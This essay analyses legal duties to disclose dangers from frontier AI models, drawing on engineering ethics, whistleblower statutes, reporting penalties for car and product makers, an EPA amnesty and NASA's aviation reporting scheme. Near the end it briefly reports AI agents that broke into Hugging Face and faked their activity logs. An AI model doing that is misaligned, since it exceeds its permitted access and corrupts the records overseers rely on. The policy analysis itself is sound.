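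A legislature could use health and security agencies in the same way for the biological result. A health agency could check whether vaccines, drugs and tests would work against the weapon, and could ask DNA synthesis companies to watch for certain orders. A security agency could judge whether the developer's computers were secure enough to hold the model. These steps take months, so the agencies would need the report well before the model's release.

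The comparison with tuberculosis is imperfect because a health department starts with an infected person, whereas these agencies would start with a test result that may never lead to an attack. They could easily file it and do nothing. In *Tarasoff*, Moore reported the danger to the campus police, but they released Poddar and nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff. A law that lets developers warn an agency instead of unknown victims should therefore require the agency to reply to the developer by a fixed date, say what it will do, and decide whether anyone else needs to know.

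## Duties and protections of individual engineers and employees

A company knows about a danger only because someone who works for it does, and the law could place a duty to disclose directly on that person. Engineering codes of ethics have long required engineers to put public safety before an employer's wishes, and state licensing boards can discipline some of those who don't. Almost nobody who builds AI models answers to such a board. Employees of AI companies instead have whistleblower protection, which forbids punishing them for reporting a danger but does not require them to report it.

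### The engineer's duty to notify

In its *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary American association, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers must keep their clients' secrets except where the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure.

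The duty covers lawful dangers because it does not depend on anyone breaking a rule. How far an engineer must go depends on the danger. In one opinion from NSPE's ethics board, an engineer had warned a homeowner that an overloaded roof would probably fail in the next heavy snow. The owner's lawyer told the engineer to have no further involvement, and weeks passed without repairs. The board thought the engineer should explain the risk to the lawyer but did not have to go to the authorities immediately. In another case, about a house on a site that might flood, the board found no duty to report because the likely harm was to property. That is hard to reconcile with the code, which mentions property as well as life.

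The code binds only members of the society. Many state licensing boards have given a similar duty legal force by adopting it in their rules, often from model rules by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying. These boards can reprimand an engineer who stays silent, or suspend or revoke the engineer's licence. California's weaker conduct rules allow a licensed engineer to disclose confidential information about a hazard to the public, but do not require it.

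Licensing mainly affects engineers who offer their services to the public and sign plans for structures such as buildings and bridges. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) describes an engineer at a company whose managers had no engineering degrees and could not do the calculations. State law did not require the engineer to sign or seal the company's documents, so the company could go ahead without the engineer's signature. Federal mine inspectors seemed unconcerned about the company's above-ground buildings unless there was an accident. NSPE's ethics board restated the engineer's duty to protect the public.

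Licensing covers software engineers even less. The examiners' council introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. No state requires a licence to train or test an AI model.

### The unsafe building

In 1985 a California state senator asked the attorney general about an engineer who is hired by a building's owner to inspect it and finds that it violates building standards and that the occupants are at imminent risk of serious injury. The owner refuses to repair the building or tell anyone, and orders the engineer to keep the findings confidential. *Opinion No. 85-208* (Van de Kamp and Da Vigo, 1985) concluded that the engineer must warn the occupants or, if that is not feasible, notify the local building officials or another appropriate authority.

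They based this duty on *Tarasoff*, the case about the therapist whose patient killed a young woman, rather than on licensing law. Like the therapist, the engineer knows of a specific, imminent danger and has a special relationship with the person responsible for it. The occupants of a building are a readily identifiable group, unlike the neighbourhood children in *Thompson*. No statute required engineers to report such defects, and staying silent about a defect that the engineer had not caused did not violate the state's engineering act. They also doubted that silence counted as negligence in the practice of engineering, for which the engineer could have lost the licence.

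Courts give an attorney general's opinion some weight but do not have to follow it. The comparison with *Tarasoff* is also strained, because a therapist treats the dangerous person, while this engineer has only inspected a building for its owner. Still, the reasoning is useful for lawful dangers. Although the senator's question assumed a violation of building standards, the argument relies only on the risk and the identifiable victims, so it might also apply to a building that met an outdated standard but was about to fall down.

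### The Citicorp tower

The best-known case of an engineer disclosing a danger is William LeMessurier's. He designed the steel frame of Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that stands on four columns at the middle of its sides rather than at its corners. According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a student's question in June 1978 led LeMessurier to check how the finished tower would behave in winds that struck it diagonally. He found that these winds increased the strain on some of its braces by 40%. He had also just learned that the builders had bolted the joints in the braces instead of welding them, and the strain on the bolts increased by 160%.

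The second figure is larger because the wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight holds it together, and the bolts carry only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 4 and the weight resists with 3, the bolts carry 1. When the wind's pull rises by 40% to 5.6, the weight still resists with 3, so the bolts carry 2.6.

LeMessurier calculated that each year there was a 1 in 16 chance of a storm strong enough to bring the tower down. The chance was 1 in 55 if a machine at the top that reduced swaying kept running, but a storm might cut off the electricity it needed. Sources disagree on whether the design broke any rule. Morgenstern writes that the city's building code required calculations only for winds that hit the faces squarely, while Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, quotes an engineer who thought the code implied calculations for winds from any direction.

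LeMessurier considered saying nothing, but he told the architect's lawyer on 31 July, his insurer's lawyers on 1 August, Citicorp on 2 August and city officials on 8 August. He did this despite a warning from someone at the insurer not to discuss the matter with anyone else. Citicorp agreed to have steel plates welded over more than 200 joints at night, while tenants kept using the building by day.

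But on the day of the meeting with the city, the bank told the public in a press release that the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". It presented the work as a precaution, and LeMessurier had supplied the excuse that new data suggested slightly stronger winds. The city's acting building commissioner gave reporters the same explanation. A *New York Times* reporter was trying to reach LeMessurier the next day when a strike closed the city's main newspapers.

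Kremer adds that officials secretly planned to evacuate 156 city blocks and that the Red Cross estimated a collapse could kill up to 200,000 people. Hurricane Ella headed for New York on 1 September, then turned out to sea. The welders finished in October, and the public did not learn of the danger until Morgenstern's article appeared in 1995.

NSPE's ethics board later considered a hypothetical case with nearly the same facts. According to NSPE's *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026), the board decided that the structural engineer and the city's engineer both acted unethically by keeping the secret. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim, but decided that this did not justify leaving thousands of people in danger for months with only an untested evacuation plan to protect them. In the board's view, the structural engineer should have told the client that he would notify the authorities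 unless the client promptly carried out a plan to notify them.

This conclusion is sensible, but the code's notification rule does not easily support it, because the rule applies when someone overrules the engineer, and Citicorp had agreed to every repair LeMessurier wanted. The board had to rely mainly on the general duty to hold safety paramount. An AI law that applied only when an employee was "overruled" would leave a large gap, because it would not cover a worried researcher whose manager says the company is looking into the problem.

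The alarm may also have been false. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, later calculated that if the tower was safe in head-on winds, it was also safe in diagonal ones, whether its joints were bolted or welded, and did not need the stronger braces. LeMessurier was still right to act on the best evidence he had in 1978. But secrecy made it harder for others to check his work. Engineers Ireland notes that he lectured about the case for years without releasing his internal report or the wind-tunnel tests. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* reports that the historian Michael Greenburg eventually found LeMessurier's main file on the case among his papers at Harvard.

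Kremer reports that LeMessurier, whom textbooks praised for disclosing a danger, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1996 that he knew of another important building, fifty storeys high, that was likely to collapse. He would not identify it, and apparently felt free to keep that information to himself.

Warning New Yorkers about the Citicorp tower would have let them stay away from it and would not have made a storm more likely. The case for secrecy is stronger in the biological example, where publishing the details could help criminals. But Citicorp shows the risk of relying on officials alone, since the city knew the truth and repeated the cover story.

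### Codes of ethics for computing

The main professional societies for computing have similar codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) says that computing professionals must report signs of risks that might cause harm. It adds that they may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders do not act, but warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm. The IEEE, a society for electrical and computer engineers, tells members in its code to promptly disclose any factors that might endanger the public.

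Neither society licenses anyone. Either can at most expel a member who stays silent, and an AI researcher can have a full career without joining either. The codes also don't protect members whose employers fire them for following the rules.

### What protects an AI employee in California

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority over the matter. Its main gap, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* from LawAI, a legal research institute, is that it does not protect an employee who reports a lawful danger, such as the biological result.

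California's SB 53 filled part of this gap in January 2026. It prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing information or using a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

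If a company fires an employee after a disclosure, the employee has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with its directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report.

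Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* shows that the scope of this definition is uncertain. Read narrowly, it covers only a few members of the safety team, but a broad reading includes everyone who works on information security, because in this part of the act a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

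The San Francisco Public Press argued that the law protects less broadly than it appears to. It reported that amendments in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, excluded contractors, board members and most employees from direct protection for reporting dangers. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said the law was the first he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that break no law, but the newspaper pointed out that aviation, car and railway workers already had such protection.

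Much of this criticism is fair, but the newspaper is wrong to say that SB 53 does not protect employees who speak before harm occurs. The law lets covered employees disclose a danger, which can exist before anyone is hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list determines which employees are covered and which incidents companies must report, not what those employees may disclose. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof that a catastrophe would happen, though it is hard to judge whether a new kind of risk threatens 51 people or 49.

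The best reply to the critics, from LawAI's analysis, is that section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 created many new violations to report. A receptionist who reasonably believed that the company had failed to report an incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or broken its own safety framework could tell the state without losing their job. This does not help an employee who knows of a danger that the company has handled lawfully, unless they are a "covered employee" under SB 53.

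LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) warned that protecting only reports about breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem by protecting covered employees who report dangers directly. But each promise a large developer leaves out of its framework still reduces what everyone else there can safely report.

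Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing as a way to protect trade secrets and stop people from using the law unfairly against companies. The worry about secrets is reasonable, but the law already addresses it by limiting who may receive a report, so there seems little reason to exclude a contractor who ran the dangerous test.

### Protection in other places

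New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover dangers as well as violations. The table also includes a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law | Who is protected | Lawful dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | None |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
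| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Same group as SB 53 | Same danger as SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Few, since it mainly covers breaches of EU law |
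| Federal bill | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |

An employee of an AI company in Illinois is better off under the state's general law than under SB 315, the law written for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, SB 315 expressly creates no private right of action, so an employee who wanted to sue over a dismissal would probably have to use the general law. New York chose to rely on its general law for AI workers, which looks like the better decision.

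The EU whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee who knows of a danger that no law specifically prohibits may be able to report it as a breach of the act, because the act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the directive, an authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give substantive feedback within three months (Ganz and Koch, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, 2026). California sets no such deadlines for its attorney general to reply to employees of AI companies.

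The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for example where the danger is imminent. AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, about an early draft of the bill, called for similar protection in California. Ganz and Koch advise against such protection in American laws because they consider it unprecedented there, but in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled for a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. A better reason for caution is that publishing some AI findings could help criminals.

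Senator Chuck Grassley and six colleagues from both parties introduced the federal bill in 2025. It would protect reports of dangers and of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. Bullock and Arnold thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure, but Congress had not passed it when they wrote.

### Agreements to stay silent

A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee from revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is based only on public facts. The exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI included both restrictions. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that people who signed could not tell anyone the agreement existed.

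LawAI notes that American law generally lets adults sign away their rights, so another company could still propose a similar agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will refuse, and the threat of a lawsuit alone may keep them quiet. SB 53 bans agreements that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not ban a promise never to criticise the company in public.

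Trade secret law is another obstacle. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The results of an unpublished evaluation could well be a trade secret. An employee who reports them because they show a danger that breaks no law does not clearly qualify for the immunity, and a new whistleblower law should extend it to such employees.

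Employees may also keep quiet because of their pay or immigration status. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts would probably let a wrongly dismissed employee recover lost shares, but the whistleblower statutes do not explicitly provide for this. A foreign employee who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country long before a court hears the case.

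### A duty to report or a permission

If the law only permits disclosure, each employee has to decide whether to take these risks. A duty would make some conversations easier, because a researcher could tell a manager that the report was legally required, and colleagues would have less reason to see it as disloyal. A licensed engineer can already say something similar, and also has some bargaining power, since a client who fires one engineer may need another to sign the plans. AI researchers lack that bargaining power because an AI company doesn't need anyone's signature.

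But a personal duty could make people inside the company less candid. If everyone who understood the biological result had to report it, managers would have a reason to show it to five people instead of thirty, and evaluators might write their conclusions more vaguely. A law could reduce this problem by making the duty easy to meet. The chemical rules do this by letting most employees report inside the company.

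A more serious problem is that, after a disaster, a company could blame a junior evaluator who had seen the test and failed to report it, even if senior managers had known as much and had far more power to act. Part 21, the nuclear rule, avoids this by placing the personal penalty on directors and responsible officers.

The threat of punishment can also deter people from disclosing their own mistakes. Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the Citicorp repairs, asked, "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier, why should anybody ever talk?" LeMessurier's insurer agreed to pay $2 million, nobody sued him, and his reputation improved. An engineer who expected to lose his licence might have kept quiet.

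A personal duty could also affect hiring. If only safety staff faced fines for silence, some good researchers would choose other work in the same company, where they would know less and not face the fines. A permission to disclose that covered only safety staff would let the company control who is protected, because it decides who holds those jobs and can give the work to unprotected contractors.

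A drafter who imposes a duty to report dangers must also protect the people who carry it out. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may deny protection to a safety researcher who reports a danger by arguing that the report was part of the researcher's normal job ("duty speech") and therefore not whistleblowing. A legal duty to report would make that argument easier. Section 1102.5 expressly rejects the argument, but SB 53's clause on dangers does not mention it.

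The best arrangement would probably require staff to report dangerous findings inside the company and a named officer to pass them on to the regulator. Any employee or contractor who thought the officer had failed to do so could go to the regulator directly. The officer and the company would face fines for failing to report.

### The researcher with the biological result

If the researcher who ran the biological test works for a large frontier developer in California, no law requires them to tell anyone outside the company. Reporting the result to a manager is presumably part of the job, and an ACM member would have an ethical obligation to go further if managers ignored it. The 1985 opinion on unsafe buildings does not apply here, because the people in danger are not an identifiable group.

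The researcher is very likely a covered employee because they are responsible for assessing this kind of risk. They may use the company's anonymous channel, which requires only a good-faith belief that there is a danger. But the company may be able to work out who filed the report, and protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. The researcher may also go to the attorney general or a federal authority.

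The harder issue is whether the result shows a specific and substantial danger while the model is still on the company's servers. The company could argue that help with one step is not expert-level help with a weapon and that outsiders cannot use the model. The researcher's position would be stronger if the company had scheduled a release or had poor security. It would be stronger still if the company had misled the public about the result, because the researcher would then be reporting a violation of law.

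The researcher cannot safely tell a journalist, a rival laboratory or the public. The company could fire the researcher and sue over the confidential information, and SB 53 would provide no defence. The same is true if the researcher tells California's public health department, which might be able to prepare for an attack. For lawful dangers, the act protects reports to the attorney general and federal authorities but not to other state agencies. If one of the thirty people who know the result is a contractor in California, that person has no clear protection even for a report to the attorney general.

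## Getting firms to comply

A company that reports a danger gives the regulator evidence against itself, and may have to delay a product or face a lawsuit. If nobody outside the company knows about the danger, keeping quiet will often be cheaper. American regulators have tried to change this by punishing companies and executives who fail to report. One regulator also offered chemical companies an amnesty for past failures to report, and another promised not to punish pilots who report their own mistakes.

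### Fines for carmakers

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after a series of fatal crashes in which the tread peeled off Firestone tyres, mostly on Ford Explorers. Ford had already replaced such tyres in several other countries without telling the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under NHTSA's rules, a company that makes at least 5,000 light vehicles must file a quarterly report that lists the deaths and injuries people have blamed on the vehicles and gives the number of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims. The company does not have to work out whether a defect was the cause.

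In November 2014 Honda revealed that it had left 1,729 deaths and injuries out of these reports over eleven years. Eight of the cases involved ruptured Takata air bags, according to *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths* (Nawaguna, 2015). Honda gave three explanations in NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the matter that December. Staff had not entered the dates of some claims in a database, the reporting software had coding errors, and the company had interpreted "notice" to exclude certain third-party documents.

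None of these explanations involves a decision to hide anything, and a fine cannot deter a mistake that nobody has noticed. But Honda admitted that it learned of the omissions in 2011 and took no action for three years (Claims Journal, 2016). The fine suited that delay better than it suited the original errors.

Honda paid $35 million for failing to report deaths and injuries and another $35 million for failing to report warranty and similar claims. *Government Fines Honda $70 Million* (2015) called the total the largest auto safety fine in US history. The first penalty was about $20,000 for each unreported death or injury. Congress had capped the fine for each series of violations at $35 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation wanted a cap of $300 million, and Congress raised it to $105 million in 2015.

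In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million over a faulty ignition switch that could slip out of position while someone was driving, cutting the engine and disabling the air bags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. A carmaker must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists, and some GM staff knew about the switch for years before the company made that determination. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case in which prosecutors said it had concealed the defect from NHTSA for about twenty months. NHTSA had considered investigating the air bags in 2007, partly because of reports of fatal crashes, but decided not to. Better reporting by GM might therefore have achieved little without a regulator more willing to investigate.

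### What Cruise left out

Since June 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. The duty applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not it was at fault. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, and since June 2025 they have had five.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

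NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million, and the company paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the state said the company had misrepresented safety information. This immediately stopped Cruise's driverless business in the state, which must have hurt the company far more than the $2 million in fines.

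American states cannot suspend an AI developer's permit, as California did with Cruise, because a developer does not need a permit to release a model. A legislature could come close by barring a company from releasing a model until a senior officer certifies that its reports about the model are complete. The certificate should expressly cover omissions, since much of what Cruise reported was true but incomplete.

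### Prison for executives

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires individual directors and officers, as well as companies, to report dangerous products. Charley Loh and Simon Chu ran Gree USA, a California company that sold dehumidifiers made in China. According to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, by September 2012 they had received multiple reports that the machines were defective and could catch fire. They kept selling the machines for at least six months without disclosing the problem. Recall notices later linked more than 450 fires to a larger group of Gree dehumidifiers that included theirs.

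In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. The law firm Cooley's note *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that both men appealed. Their personal fines were only $12,000 and $5,000. Gree USA had already received a $500,000 criminal fine as part of a $91 million settlement that covered two related companies and provided for payments to victims.

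Prosecutors have rarely used these powers. The act dates from 1972, but the first criminal case against a company under it was the Gree settlement in 2021. The second was against Royal Sovereign. Between 2008 and 2014, the company sold more than 33,000 portable air conditioners that could catch fire, and it did not recall them until 2021. Morrison Foerster's *Air Conditioner Recall Leads to Second-Ever Corporate Criminal CPSA Resolution* (2025) reports that the company pleaded guilty and agreed to the maximum civil penalty of $16.025 million, or about $480 for each air conditioner. In April 2026 a court added a criminal fine of $8 million, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026).

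Fines that large would make most importers report, if they expected to pay them. But Royal Sovereign was fined more than ten years after its last sale, and the Gree executives were sentenced twelve years after they failed to report. Penalties that come so late do less to deter managers who expect to have retired by then.

### Working out whether silence pays

The present AI penalties are weak. Suppose a legislature required developers to report findings like the biological result, and kept California's maximum penalty of $1 million. A developer expects that reporting the result would delay its model's release by a month and cost $50 million in profit. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the state would discover an unreported result. The $50 million and the 20% are invented, but with these figures the expected penalty for not reporting is at most $200,000, far less than the profit lost by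 reporting.

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it, so here it is $200,000. By keeping quiet, the company avoids a cost 250 times as large. The table compares other penalties, with the European one calculated for a developer whose worldwide turnover is $20 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 20% | $0.2 million | $50 million |
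| California, $1 million | 100% | $1 million | $50 million |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation, $3 million | 20% | $0.6 million | $50 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover, $600 million | 20% | $120 million | $50 million |

If the chance of detection is 20%, a penalty would have to reach $250 million for the expected penalty to equal the cost of the delay. Only the European maximum is high enough, and the Commission would have to impose at least two-fifths of it. Better detection alone would not be enough in California, because a company certain to be caught would still pay only 2% of what the delay would cost.

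If the company saw only a one-in-ten chance that reporting would cause a delay, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $5 million, still 25 times the expected penalty. Under California's penalty, staying silent costs less than reporting unless the chance of a delay is below 0.4%.

The calculation leaves out the other losses a company might suffer on discovery, such as lawsuits, lost customers and the resignation of staff who thought they worked for a careful company. These losses can be much larger than the regulator's fine, as GM found. The calculation also treats the company as a single person. The executive who decides to withhold the result might gain little from an earlier release, and a 20% chance of three years in prison would probably outweigh that gain, whatever the company stood to lose.

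Higher penalties can discourage companies from admitting past failures to report. A company that discovers it should have reported something two years ago has more reason to hide the discovery if the penalty for the old failure is very large. It may also stop looking through its old files.

### The chemical amnesty

In 1990, recent enforcement cases suggested that some chemical companies were explaining away serious findings, such as tumours in test animals, instead of reporting them to EPA under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. Some companies replied that EPA's penalties were so high that they discouraged audits of past studies.

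In February 1991 EPA offered companies a deal, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up by 2 May would search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million. In return, EPA would not penalise it further for reporting those studies late. The company had to accept that each late study was a violation, and EPA would treat it as a repeat offender if it broke the duty again. EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

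The amnesty price was low compared with the penalties. At the statutory rate of $25,000 a day, withholding one study for a year could cost about $9.1 million. Even a company that put its chance of being caught at only 1% faced an expected penalty of about $91,000, six times the amnesty price for a human study. Because total amnesty payments were capped, a company that handed over 67 human studies, or 167 others, could submit the rest at no extra charge.

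California's current penalty is too small for this scheme to work there. A developer that expected to lose $200,000 by staying silent would not pay more than that to confess, and might stay silent even if confessing were free.

Companies sent EPA thousands of late studies under the amnesty. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), in *Toxic Substances*, a history written for an association of former EPA staff, put the number of substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000. The amnesty, which companies joined in a single spring, therefore probably accounts for a sizeable share of them. For the duty's first fourteen years, EPA had been missing much of the information it thought the law required companies to report.

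The number of late studies is still a poor measure of how many companies had broken the law. A lawyer whose client had already reached the $1 million cap had good reason to send in every doubtful study, since doing so protected the client from further penalties. The rules were also unclear in places. EPA later decided not to charge amnesty penalties for studies of chemicals released into the environment, because it had needed to revise its guidance on when companies should report them.

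The amnesty also failed to bring out some of the most important information. EPA (2004) dated DuPont's failures to report on PFOA from June 1981 to March 2001, a period that includes the whole amnesty. The deal may have offered little to a company in DuPont's position, because EPA could waive its own penalties but could not stop people living near a plant from suing once the studies were on file. An amnesty works better for studies that a company has forgotten or misjudged than for ones it has good reason to hide.

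EPA used the same idea on a smaller scale with Hewlett-Packard. After a complaint in 1998, the company agreed to audit its other facilities, and EPA agreed that it would owe no more than $600,000 for whatever the audit found. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, Hewlett-Packard then submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which would otherwise have been a million-dollar case.

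EPA has also had a permanent policy of reducing penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* summarises a study in which Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999. They found that over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and they considered the typical disclosure relatively minor. That is a fair criticism of a policy meant to reduce pollution, but reporting violations matter more under a disclosure duty, because withholding a safety study is itself a reporting violation.

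EPA described the 1991 offer as a one-time programme, and a legislature should also offer any amnesty for AI developers only once. Companies that expect another in a few years can save money by waiting for it. The best time for an amnesty would be just before a new duty takes effect, when developers will have old evaluations that nobody has reviewed with that duty in mind.

### Immunity for pilots

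On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in April 1975 with a voluntary scheme for reporting hazards and mistakes. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, and in August it arranged for NASA to receive the reports. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that identifies the person reporting, returns it as proof of filing and normally keeps no copy. It then removes anything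 in the report that could identify the people involved, and passes urgent warnings to the FAA without names.

The scheme also has a use restriction, a rule that stops the authorities from using a report against the person who filed it. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards with the names attached. It can still act on what it learns elsewhere, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. In that case the FAA may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

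- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

The short deadline matters because it makes pilots report before they know whether anyone else has noticed. The staff also have to be independent, and NASA does not allow its analysts to have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. When the scheme was 46 years old, the FAA wrote that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

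NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when it is safe and useful for them. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous flying is. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, advice from a pilots' association, notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so a pilot who thinks a controller noticed an error has more reason to report it than one whose error left no trace. Two pilots and a controller may all report the same event, and reports may rise only because detection has improved. The total also cannot show that the scheme prevents crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also changed.

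The scheme would suit many of the near misses that AI researchers see. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent access to the internet could describe what it did next without fearing a penalty, and other developers could check for the same mistake. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments try "safe harbor" protections to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

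Two features of aviation would be hard to reproduce in frontier AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who reported an event. Frontier developers are so few that others in the industry could often guess which company a report concerned. A pilot also has a personal licence to protect and normally files alone, while a company decides what to report after its lawyers and managers have discussed it, and few decisions of that kind are inadvertent.

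### Finding what companies have not reported

All these methods depend on some chance of discovery. A company has no reason to take up an amnesty or a waiver if it is sure the regulator will never find out.

Regulators need records to inspect. As under the nuclear rules, these should include a company's evaluations of problems it decided not to report. GovAI adds that the law should specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of identifying which agent did what. The agents that broke into Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs, so developers also need to store logs where their agents cannot alter them.

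Audits can find failures like Honda's, where the data existed but never reached the report. NHTSA required Honda to commission two outside audits of its reporting, and both audit reports had to be public, with no part withheld as legally privileged or commercially confidential. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, but the public will see a redacted version, as Levi and colleagues explain. Some redaction is reasonable for a report that might describe how to misuse a model, but the regulator should receive the full text.

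An auditor sees mostly what the company provides, so a government may also need the power to inspect companies directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from model providers and conduct its own evaluations of their models, including by accessing source code. California's SB 53 gives no agency a comparable right to inspect, so the state mostly has to wait until it has grounds for an investigation.

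Paying informants is another way to raise the chance of detection. A 2015 law lets NHTSA give a motor industry whistleblower between 10% and 30% of penalties above $1 million. In 2021 the agency paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer whose information led to penalties against Hyundai and Kia. In comparison, 30% of California's maximum AI penalty would be $300,000, well below a year's pay for many engineers at frontier companies.

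### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 two frontier AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

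Evaluators who work inside a company may notice dangers that it has overlooked or chosen not to report. But readers cannot check a conclusion if the company has redacted the evidence for it.

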